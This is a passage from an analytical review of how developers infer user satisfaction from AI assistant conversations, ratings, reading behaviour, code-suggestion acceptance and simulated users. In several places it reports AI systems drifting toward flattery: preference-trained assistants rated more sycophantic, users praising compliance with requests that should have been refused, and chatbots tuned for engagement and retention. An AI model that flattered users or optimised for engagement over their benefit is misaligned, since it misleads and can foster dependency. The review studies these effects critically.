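After one response from each, people chose the assistant with user representations in 32 per cent of trials, the pooled one in 28 per cent, the unmodified one in 22 per cent and the one with a profile in 18 per cent. After longer conversations, they rated the assistant with user representations 5.8 points higher than the unmodified one on a 100-point scale, and the pooled one 4.3 points higher. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from training on everyone's preferences together, without tailoring the assistant to individuals.

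Individual tailoring might help more in other settings. Kirk and colleagues suggest that participants may have returned to the topics and writing style they used two years earlier. The pooled model could then have matched each kind of prompt to the kind of response the prompt's writer liked, even without information about who wrote it.

The profiles appear to have made the assistant worse, but much of the difference was due to response length. Assistants with a profile wrote the shortest responses, and people again tended to choose longer ones. After the researchers adjusted for length, the profile no longer had a clear effect on which assistant people chose or ranked first. The experiment also used fairly small models and simple prompts, so it is weak evidence about the memory features of ChatGPT or Claude.

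The experiment also tested whether a language model with a profile could stand in for the person. GPT-4o read each participant's profile and four conversations, then ranked the assistants. It reproduced the assistants' overall popularity almost exactly but picked the participant's favourite only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also favoured whichever conversation came first. Simulated users may help a developer compare versions of an assistant, but they are a poor guide to what a particular person wants.

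### The case for personalising and the risk

No single style of response can satisfy people who disagree about whether an assistant should seem human. Some preferences also appear to last. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own written instructions from 2023, 92 per cent agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

How many people want personalisation is less clear. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found requests for customisation in 12 per cent of the original instructions. Kirk and colleagues used a language model to extract preferences from the returning participants' instructions, then grouped similar ones. By this method, 42 per cent asked for personalised guidance in 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. The two studies defined the category differently, and the second covered only returning participants, but the gap still shows how uncertain such percentages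 are.

People also care how an assistant learns about them. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, methods that use people's stated preferences or ratings averaged 74 on a 100-point scale of acceptability, while methods that infer preferences in other ways averaged 53. Inferences from psychological characteristics or bodily responses were the least acceptable. Chat history fell in between. People found it useful but felt it gave them less control.

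The main worry is that personalisation will give people only what they already favour. If the owner of the dog-grooming business usually chooses praise over criticism, an assistant that learns her tastes will praise her next plan too. A pooled model can adapt to her only so far, because it also learns from people who prefer criticism. A personalised model can give those people's choices much less weight.

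Training on preferences can encourage flattery even without personalisation. In PRISM-X, a language model scored the responses of both preference-trained assistants as more sycophantic and more like a friend's than those of the other assistants. People rated responses with these traits higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Kirk and colleagues did not measure whether these assistants left anyone worse off. None of the studies in this section tested whether personalised assistants narrow people's views, so that part of the worry is plausible but unproven.

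Movva and colleagues propose letting developers and users personalise low-risk features, such as formatting, while leaving political content alone. This is a sensible compromise, but it requires features that have names and someone to decide which ones are harmless. A name can make a feature sound more harmless than it is. Optimism in the Community Alignment responses, for example, involved more than tone. The optimistic responses also tended to leave out criticism, so a user who asked for a more cheerful assistant might no longer hear about the flaws in her plans.

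## Inferring satisfaction from conversations and reading behaviour

Few users press a thumbs button, but many correct the assistant, thank it, ask again or stop reading halfway. Software can count return visits and accepted suggestions, but someone has to interpret these reactions before a developer can use them.

### Turning follow-up messages into labels

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a procedure in which a language model reads the whole conversation and copies out every passage where the user reacts to the assistant's work. The model labels each passage as a rephrasing, a report of an error with a correction, a report of an error without one, a request for clarification, or praise. Another model then decides whether acting on the reaction would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question,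 or whether the reaction reflects only this user's taste or circumstances.

Suppose a user asks for a two-day plan for Paris, starting on a Tuesday, and the assistant puts the Louvre on the first day. She sends five more messages, and the assistant revises the plan as the conversation continues. Near the end, it asks if she needs anything else.

| Her message | Label | Would acting on it help others? |
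|---|---|---|
| "The Louvre is shut on Tuesdays. Put it on Wednesday." | Error, with a correction | Yes, anyone starting on a Tuesday |
| "Are you sure it opens at nine?" | Asks for clarification | Only if the time was wrong |
| "Too many museums. My kids are four and six." | Error, without a correction | No, this depends on her family |
| "Great, that works." | Praise | Nothing to fix |
| "No, nothing else for Paris. Now do two days in Lyon." | None | Not applicable, because this is a new request |

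The last message starts with "no" and repeats most of her original request with one word changed. A classifier could mislabel it as a complaint or a rephrasing, and record that she disliked a plan she had just praised. The classifier needs the earlier messages to label it correctly.

Some methods would count the Lyon request as a good sign. *BoRP* (2026) uses a five-point scale of "user acceptance" on which related follow-up questions and a series of similar tasks earn 4 points, one below enthusiastic praise. That seems right for this user, but another user might ask about Lyon because she had given up on getting a sensible plan for Paris.

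The last step matters because an assistant trained on the complaint about museums might learn to leave museums out of everyone's plan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model for this step, and it classified only 47.9 per cent of the complaints in a collection of real conversations as relevant to other users. A person who reviewed 165 of the model's decisions agreed with 86 per cent, disagreed with 7 per cent and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest.

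Classes with the same name can also differ between studies. In Liu, Zhang and Choi's *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, users who ask for clarification want information that the answer left out, while in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study they doubt the answer or want the assistant to check it. Counts of this class are therefore not comparable between the two papers.

### How reliable the labels are

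Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M (conversations from the site now called LMArena) and WildChat (conversations with GPT models). When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations independently, their agreement was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on its exact class, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

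GPT-4o-mini did much worse, finding only 36 per cent of the messages that the researchers had marked as feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 39 per cent contained no feedback. Newer models may well do better, but a developer should still check a sample by hand before counting complaints. As with thumbs ratings, a new version of the assistant could seem better only because the classifier misses more of the complaints about it.

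The researchers also had to simplify by giving each message one label, although a user may both praise and criticise an answer in the same message. They also assumed that feedback was about the latest response, although a user may be returning to an earlier one.

Praise was rare, and prompts whose answers earned it were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen prompts. In examples the researchers read, users praised the model for going along with requests it should have refused. LMArena's visitors also voted for unsafe answers, so a developer who simply rewards praised responses could make an assistant less safe. Refusals did not explain the complaints. They made up less than 3 per cent of responses, and their share was about the same whether users complained, praised the answer or did neither.

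### Scoring whole conversations

A developer may want one satisfaction score for a conversation instead of a label for each message. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics). A language model reads labelled conversations and identifies what users write when they are satisfied or dissatisfied. It turns these patterns into two rubrics, which a language model then uses to score new conversations. Lin and colleagues report that SPUR was more accurate than earlier methods based on embeddings.

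*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a prompt in this style. The language model checks each item in the rubrics, lists the ones that match, and gives a verdict with a confidence level and a one-sentence reason. A developer who doubts a verdict can look at the items that matched, which isn't possible when a reward model gives only a single number.

*Speaking the Right Language* (2025) combines the two rubrics into one score between −100 and 100 by subtracting the dissatisfaction score from the satisfaction score. This loses some information, because a conversation in which the user liked some things and was annoyed by others (70 for satisfaction, 60 for dissatisfaction) gets the same score of 10 as one in which the user hardly reacted (10 and 0).

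Scores that could all be called satisfaction measure different things, depending on where their labels came from. If the labels came from thumbs ratings, SPUR learns from the few users who press the buttons. For *LLM-Rubric* (2025), raters judged other people's conversations after being told to "imagine you are the user". In *ConDABench* (2025), a test of assistants that analyse data, experts helped decide what makes a good conversation, and one criterion is whether the assistant eventually gave a solution, correct or not.

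Researchers validate an estimator by comparing its outputs with labels it did not learn from. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) tested SPUR this way on three sets of labelled dialogues, where SPUR's results on the various measures ranged from 32 to 67 out of 100. Those results are poor, but the comparison was somewhat unfair. SPUR sorts conversations into satisfied and dissatisfied, but the labels included a neutral class, so the researchers had to count scores near zero as neutral. They were also proposing a rival method.

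A rubric validated on one product may not work on another. *Speaking the Right Language* describes its rubric as "human-validated" and refers to Lin and colleagues for the details. Users of a customer-service bot may show satisfaction differently from programmers, so developers should repeat the validation on their own users.

### What 87 per cent agreement proves

*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated satisfaction in 378 programming conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. A DeepSeek model scored each response from 1 to 5. Experts and graduate students reviewed about a fifth of the sample, and their results matched the model's in more than 87 per cent of cases.

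This is good evidence that the model can replace those reviewers. It is much weaker evidence about the users' actual satisfaction, which they never reported. The reviewers and the model read the same transcripts, so they would make some of the same mistakes. If a user copied some code, found that it didn't run and closed the window, the transcript would end with a confident answer and no complaint. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could overlook users who abandon a conversation.

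The reviewers also relied partly on wording, taking thanks as a sign of satisfaction and words such as "no" and "not" as a frequent sign of dissatisfaction. By that rule, "No, nothing else for Paris" would count against a plan the user liked. If the model gave weight to the same words, it would agree with the reviewers on the wrong answer.

Some agreement is also due to chance. If the model and the reviewers each called 80 per cent of responses satisfactory at random, they would still agree on 68 per cent of them (0.8² + 0.2²). Agreement of 87 per cent would then be only about 60 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The real scores had five levels, so chance agreement would be different, but Zhang and colleagues give no chance-corrected figure for this check.

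They also ran a second test, with less favourable results. Students scored satisfaction for 112 whole conversations, because the users had given no scores themselves. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o overestimated satisfaction compared with the students, and SPUR's scores were also biased. The students agreed with one another only a little over 70 per cent of the time, so their scores were not a very reliable standard. Still, a model that matches reviewers on single responses can evidently misjudge a whole conversation.

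These doubts affect the study's finding that satisfaction falls as conversations get longer. The study also found that longer conversations contain more bug fixing, and its reviewers treated a user's report of an error as a sign of dissatisfaction, so conversations with many bug reports would get low scores almost by definition. Some of those users may have been happy to fix a hard problem in ten messages. In the Alexa Prize, where users gave the ratings themselves, longer conversations scored higher, although those were social chats.

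A better check would be to ask a random sample of users how satisfied they were as soon as they finish, then compare their answers with the estimator's scores. The developer should separately analyse conversations that ended without comment, because they contain the least evidence of satisfaction for an estimator to use.

### Whether follow-up feedback improves answers

Even if the labels are good enough, developers disagree about whether the content of a complaint helps them improve an assistant. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the original conversations, write replacements for responses that had drawn complaints. It wrote one set from the user's original prompt alone and another from the prompt, the old response and the complaint. The researchers then trained two small language models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set.

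They tested the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on part of WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers, using a different scale for each test.

| Model trained, and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without feedback | MT-Bench, with feedback | WildBench, without feedback | WildBench, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
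| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Feedback improved MT-Bench scores in three of the four comparisons and made no real difference in the other. It lowered WildBench scores every time. Vicuna scored 26.0 on WildBench before any of this training, and lower after training with feedback.

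Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini saw the weaker model's old response along with the feedback, while the other new responses were written with neither. It may have revised a bad answer when it could have written a better one from scratch.

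The researchers concluded that follow-up messages are useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback is useful and that the usual way of evaluating it is flawed. In their experiment, they gave a model the old response and had it write a revision either with or without the user's feedback, which better isolates the effect of the feedback. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B wrote the revisions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them.

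On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, the judge rated the problem as fixed in 89 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's revisions written with feedback and 70 per cent of those written without it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent. But when the same judge compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, it more often preferred the one written without feedback. For Gemini 3 Flash, it chose that revision in 55 per cent of cases and the one written with feedback in 33 per cent. The rest were ties.

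Some of those choices could be reasonable, because both revisions may have fixed the problem. The researchers therefore narrowed the comparison to cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. The judge still preferred that revision just 34 per cent of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

The likely explanation is that the judge rewarded polish and missed the remaining error. Without a complaint to act on, the models made more changes to tone, length and formatting. A similar effect appears in Liu and colleagues' data from LMSYS. When a reward model compared the two kinds of new response, the one written with feedback won 48 per cent of the time if the reward model was given the complaint, but only 19 per cent if it wasn't.

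### Testing the reply

For real conversations, this argument depends on the judge being right about which problems were fixed. People checked 63 of the judge's verdicts, and the agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.24. A score this low can occur even when raw agreement is high, if both count nearly all revisions as fixed. If the person and the judge each counted 90 per cent as fixed, they would have agreed on 86 per cent of revisions. But if each counted 60 per cent as fixed, about the average of the four rates above, they would have agreed on only 64 per cent.

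The definition of success is a bigger problem. The judge read the user's complaint and decided whether the revision addressed it. One revision came from a model that had read the same complaint, so that revision would score higher even if the complaint was wrong.

Users are sometimes wrong. Suppose the user planning her trip had wrongly insisted that the Louvre closes on Wednesdays. The experiment would count a revision that moved the visit to another day as fixed, and one that correctly left it on Wednesday as a failure. If the judge preferred the correct plan, this would be recorded as the judge's mistake. Some of the judge's apparent errors on real data may therefore have been correct choices. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that their measure is only an approximation on these data. They had no human verdicts on which revision was better, because people found the long, technical responses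 too hard to compare.

Their experiment with planted errors avoids most of this difficulty. They took answers to 500 hard prompts, mostly about mathematics and programming, and had a model insert a mistake, for instance by deleting a condition that a command needed to be safe. The simulated complaint therefore pointed to a real mistake, and agreement between people and the judge was 0.81. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86 per cent of the mistakes without feedback and 96 per cent with it. When the simulated user said only that the answer was wrong, it still fixed 90 per cent. These simulated users were always right, though, so the gains are probably larger than real complaints would bring.

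Here too, the judge often overlooked an error when the two texts differed in many ways, though it could spot one when nothing else had changed. It chose an original answer over the same answer with a planted mistake at least 96 per cent of the time. But when Gemini 3 Flash had fixed a mistake with feedback but not without it, the judge preferred the corrected revision in just 55 per cent of cases. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses an LLM judge to decide whether feedback is worth collecting.

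Don-Yehiya and colleagues' finding does not overturn the WildBench result. They revised individual answers and did not train a model on the revisions, although they expect their findings to carry over. Liu and colleagues measured how trained models answered new questions. Their judge, GPT-4, may also have favoured polish, but that can't easily explain why feedback helped on MT-Bench and hurt on WildBench, because GPT-4 scored both tests.

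Both groups could be right, since a complaint may help fix one answer but be a poor guide to answering other people's questions. To test this, researchers could train one model on revisions written with user feedback and another on revisions written without it, showing the reviser the old response in both cases. They could then compare the models on questions whose answers a program can check. For open-ended requests, they could show both revisions to the user who complained, without telling her which one used her feedback.

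### Mouse and gaze

People also react while they read. Chang and colleagues tracked where paid workers pointed the mouse and, through their webcams, roughly where they looked, taking a reading about every tenth of a second. After excluding 24 of the 83 workers for poor data, the researchers had 695 tasks in which a worker compared two responses side by side.

Features taken from the recordings included how long a worker spent on each response and how far down the response they got. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used these features to predict which response the worker preferred. It was right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for a model that used only the text.

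The way they chose the features probably inflates this result. They first trained a forest on all the data and kept the 50 features it relied on most. They then tested the smaller set by cross-validation, in which a model trains on four-fifths of the data and predicts the remaining fifth, with each fifth held out in turn. The preferences in each test portion therefore influenced which features were kept.

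For example, if someone filled hundreds of columns with coin flips and kept the 50 that best matched the workers' choices across all 695 comparisons, those columns would also tend to match the choices in each test portion. The model would then score better than guessing, even though coin flips can't predict anything. Choosing the features again in each round, using only the training portion, avoids this problem.

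The researchers also report 60.7 per cent accuracy for a forest that used all the features, which avoids this problem. So about five points of the nine-point gain don't depend on feature selection. The rest may come from removing useless features, from the leak, or from both. With 695 comparisons, the five-point gain is uncertain by two or three points in either direction.

The mouse data were more useful than the webcam gaze data. Removing the gaze features from the selected set lowered accuracy to 62.7 per cent, and removing the mouse features lowered it to 60.9 per cent. Workers had to move the mouse over a long response to scroll through it, so their mouse movements indicated how much they had read. They tended to read further in the response they preferred, which fits the earlier finding that people skip more of the response they reject. Some features also covered the time when workers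 were recording their choice, so part of the signal may come after the decision. That part would help a developer predict a preference but not explain it.

Developers should be careful about inferring satisfaction from reading time. In a side-by-side comparison, more time on one response may mean that the reader likes it. When there is only one response, the reader may be absorbed or struggling with a confusing paragraph. When the researchers tried to predict workers' scores for single responses, the features explained only about 5 per cent of the variation.

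Chang and colleagues also trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.35 points with predictions that used mouse movements but not gaze, and by 0.12 with predictions from the text alone. They rose by only 0.11 when the models trained on the workers' actual choices, even though the other methods were trying to predict those choices. The researchers put this down to the training algorithm, which could give more weight to confident predictions but had no confidence levels for the actual choices. The experiment therefore doesn't show that mouse movements reveal more than asking people does.

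### Privacy and consent

A user who presses thumbs-down knows she is sending the company an opinion, but she may not know that software is classifying her complaints or timing her reading. The workers whom Chang and colleagues recorded had agreed to it, an ethics board approved the study, and the researchers stored no video and removed workers' identities before releasing the data. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

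Mouse tracking is more worrying than camera tracking for now, because any web page can follow the pointer without asking, while browsers ask for permission before a site can use the camera. It also relies on inference, which participants in PRISM-X found less acceptable than the use of ratings or stated wishes.

Follow-up messages can reveal more about a user than mouse movements can. The user planning her trip gave her children's ages to explain a complaint about museums. Discarding personal complaints before training would keep that detail out of the training data, but a model has to process the whole conversation to identify which complaints are personal. Liu and colleagues warn that training on conversations could leak private information, and ask that others use their method only for research.

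Consent to share a conversation may also not cover every use a developer wants to make of it. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for their conversation logs, but someone who agreed to that may not expect researchers to estimate her mood from the way she writes.

A developer can reduce these problems by asking permission for each kind of signal separately and by collecting less. If total reading time and the furthest point reached provide most of the useful information, the user's own device could calculate them and delete the full record of mouse movements. The developer could also record only a panel of paid volunteers. They may not read like other users, particularly if they know they are being recorded, so the developer would need to check the results against ordinary users' answers to a short survey.

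## Predicting what users will do next

Developers also predict behaviour without first deciding whether it expresses satisfaction. A chatbot company may predict whether a user will send another message or come back next month. The maker of a programming tool may predict whether a programmer will accept a suggested line of code. A developer who can't recruit thousands of testers may have a model predict what a user would write next, and test with those messages instead.

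### Continuing and returning

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional people. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on its users' behaviour instead of on preference pairs.

Each reward model was a version of GPT-2, a small language model, that estimated the probability of some event from the latest part of a conversation. One predicted whether the user would keep talking. Another predicted whether she would leave the reply alone or press the button for a new one, and a third predicted whether she would both keep talking and leave the reply alone. The app then used these models for best-of-N sampling, normally choosing from four replies to each message.

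The company gave separate groups of new users a chatbot with one of these reward models or with none, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the gains over having no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

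These are relative gains. If 10 per cent of users were normally active on day 30, a 30 per cent gain would raise that to 13 per cent.

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, the share of users still active after a given time. A developer who used conversation length as a quick substitute for retention would have picked the wrong model. The labels may explain this. A model trained to predict whether users keep talking learns from data in which the last reply of every conversation counts as a failure, even if the user just went to bed. A request for a new reply is a clearer sign that something was wrong with the old one.

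Conversation length also depends on how quickly replies arrive. Conversations became 3 per cent shorter when the company added a one-second delay, and 6 per cent shorter when it added a two-second delay. A worse model could therefore win an A/B test because it was faster.

The paper comes from the company whose product it describes, and it still has "X%" in place of some results. It treats engagement as the goal, so it doesn't examine whether the extra conversations helped users.

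With a general assistant, the same behaviour is even harder to interpret. A long conversation may mean the user is absorbed in planning a trip or is asking for the fifth time why her code won't run. A short one may mean the assistant solved the problem or the user gave up.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares more about whether users did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it says this shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

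That inference is reasonable for someone who returns each week with a new spreadsheet. It is weaker for someone who returns out of habit, out of emotional dependence on the assistant, or because her employer expects it. In the same post, OpenAI admits that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of emotional dependency and announces reminders to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in equating return with benefit, since it expects users who find ChatGPT helpful to keep subscribing.

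A survey of randomly chosen users could help show what return visits mean, but it would have to include people who stopped using the assistant, because they are most likely to have given up.

### Accepting a suggestion

Code-completion tools such as GitHub Copilot suggest code that programmers can accept with one key, usually Tab. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that they accept.

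*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) matched Copilot usage data to users' survey answers about how productive they felt. The study found that acceptance rate clearly predicted these answers, and that other measures, such as the number of suggestions shown per hour, added little. Acceptance rates vary between programming languages, but language accounted for only 17 per cent of what acceptance rate explained.

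This doesn't prove that accepting suggestions made people feel productive. Someone writing routine code gets predictable suggestions and accepts them, but she might have felt productive that day even without Copilot. Feeling productive also differs from working faster, so researchers have to measure speed separately.

Programmers can be satisfied with a tool even when they reject most of its suggestions, because they can ignore a bad one and keep typing. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, cites a study of developers at ZoomInfo, who accepted 33 per cent of suggestions and 20 per cent of suggested lines. Of these developers, 72 per cent were satisfied. If both acceptance rates cover the same suggestions, the accepted ones were on average about half as long as the rejected ones. A tool could therefore raise its acceptance rate by offering shorter suggestions,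 while writing less of the programmer's code.

Rejections are often ambiguous too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who answers the phone would count as rejecting the suggestion, and so would one who learns from it which function to use and then types the line herself.

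Programmers also accept code and then delete it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* accounts for this by counting the characters that programmers accepted and kept. In October 2025, the company reported that its new completion model had raised this count by 20 per cent and the acceptance rate by 12 per cent. Kept code is better evidence of usefulness than accepted code, though programmers also keep bugs they haven't noticed.

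In its guidance to customers, GitHub suggests that a rising acceptance rate indicates growing trust and usefulness. A rising rate could also mean that programmers have stopped checking the code, or that the tool now shows only the suggestions they are most likely to accept.

### Learning from accepted and rejected edits

Showing programmers fewer suggestions can be an improvement, because even rejected suggestions take time to read. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) explains how the code editor Cursor learns when to show a suggestion. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day.

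An older approach was to add a separate filter. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that Copilot scored each possible suggestion using 11 features, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15 per cent, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's engineers guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance.

Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to avoid unwanted suggestions. In the post's simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

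0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25 per cent, so a model that maximises its reward will show only suggestions above that threshold. Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would move the threshold to 40 per cent. Records of acceptance can't be used to choose the threshold, because that requires deciding how many interruptions one useful suggestion is worth.

The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, since an older version would have made different suggestions. Cursor therefore releases an updated version to users, collects their reactions and trains again. Each round of release and collection takes one and a half to two hours.

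The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the change came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. That probably makes the tool less distracting, but the post doesn't report whether anyone finished their work sooner.

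In February 2025, GitHub launched a similar model, which predicts the next edit to existing code. It later refined the model with reinforcement learning, using an automated grader to judge the edits. A grader can score edits that no programmer has seen, but the model may learn the grader's mistakes. A year after the launch, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, described extending the predictions to edits anywhere in a file, so the model also has to predict where the programmer will work next.

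GitHub is also collecting more data on programmers' reactions. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, from 24 April 2026 the company would train on the prompts, outputs and feedback of people with Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. GitHub's chief product officer said that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates in internal tests. Higher acceptance rates show that the model is better at predicting what programmers will accept, but they could rise even if the code didn't improve.

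### Simulating the next message

A user simulator is a model that writes what a user would say next. It lets developers test an assistant in long conversations without recruiting people. Developers usually prompt an ordinary assistant to play the user, but assistants learn in training to write clear, complete and cooperative text, and many users don't write that way.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained UserLM-8b specifically to predict what users will do next. They used GPT-4o to summarise, in general terms, the user's goal in each of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write each of the user's messages, given the summary and the conversation so far. They also trained it to output a marker after the assistant's last reply to show that the user had left.

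This marker is as ambiguous as a short conversation, so a developer can't treat a simulated user's departure as a sign of satisfaction.

One measure of realism is perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words people wrote. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely words or word fragments. UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4 on messages from PRISM, which it had not trained on. The better of two ordinary Llama assistants scored 20.8.

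Naous and colleagues also tested how simulators behave in conversation:

| Test | GPT-4o playing the user | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves when the real user left (score out of 100) | 1 | 64 |
| Sounds human, according to an AI-text detector | 3% | 80% |
| Keeps to the user's role | 39% | 94% |
| Keeps to the original request | 71% | 95% |

The detector scored real users' messages at 90 per cent. In the role test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, often failed to stay in that role and tried to answer the question.

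Naous and colleagues found that an assistant's score depended heavily on which model simulated the user. On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6 per cent when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower score more realistic.

They may be right, but they didn't have people do the same tasks. UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76 per cent of the information in the task, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-4o, and it far more often added demands that weren't in the task. Real users also leave things out and add demands, but without knowing how often they do so on these tasks, we can't tell how much of the lower score came from realism and how much from the simulator explaining the task badly.

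### When the simulated user is too cooperative

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline and a shop. The study had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, and 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8 per cent of the time.

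Simulated customers made the agent's work easier. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might say only that she needed help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages were polite and 1 per cent were short, compared with 15 and 29 per cent of people's messages.

A cooperative simulator can lead a developer to choose the wrong agent. Suppose one agent asks for missing details and another guesses them. If simulated customers always give every detail in their first message, both agents will do equally well, and the developer may choose the one that guesses because its conversations are shorter. That agent would then cancel the wrong orders when real customers leave details out.

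Simulators are also unreliable when they fill in the satisfaction survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on how human it seemed and on willingness to use it again, but slightly lower on completing the task. τ-bench's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one, isn't a good substitute for a survey either. People thought the agent had succeeded in 71 per cent of the conversations that failed this check.

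Zhou and colleagues combined six comparisons between simulators and people into an index of realism. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. UserLM-8b scored 62.0, below most of the prompted assistants, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

The difference in tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the results of Naous and colleagues. UserLM-8b was trained to follow a brief statement of a goal, while τ-bench gives the customer detailed instructions. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulator's difficulty following those instructions. The same weakness could explain part of the drop from 74.6 to 57.4 per cent in the earlier experiment.

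When the researchers tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic with a prompt based on their findings, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks.

The behavioural part of the index also compares averages, so a simulator whose customers are all mildly annoyed could match a population in which a few are furious and the rest are calm. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares the range of behaviour instead. A simulator has low precision if it often does things real users rarely do, and low recall if it fails to do things real users do. The paper found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. Combinations of simulators with complementary behaviour matched real users more closely than the individual simulators did.

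### Judging a simulator by the assistant it trains

Developers also train assistants by having them talk to simulated users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judge a simulator by how much people like the assistant it helps train. They trained copies of a small Qwen assistant, each with a different simulator, while LLM judges scored the conversations. Then 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side, choosing the better response at each turn.

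The assistant trained with a prompted role-player won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no better than chance. The one trained with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat won 58.1 per cent of comparisons with the original and 57.3 per cent of those with the assistant trained with the role-player.

The role-player's failure would have been easy to miss, because the assistant trained with it improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when tested with it. With the fine-tuned simulator, the same assistant scored only 72.9. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the role-player. Developers should therefore test an assistant with simulators it wasn't trained with, although a good result wouldn't prove that people will like it.

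The researchers trained only one assistant of this size with each simulator, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. The margins of error, about four points, don't account for that variation. The results also measure only approval, since nobody assessed the finished writing.

Fine-tuning on real users' messages seems to help in open-ended conversation, but UserLM-8b's results on τ-bench show that such a simulator can do badly elsewhere. Developers therefore need to check a simulator against people in the setting where they plan to use it. As a practical compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. If the agents rank differently with people, more simulated conversations won't resolve the disagreement.

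## Designing a test of whether satisfaction tracks benefit

An evaluator would have to define benefit before testing whether the writing assistant that participants preferred in Suh and colleagues' study also benefited them more.

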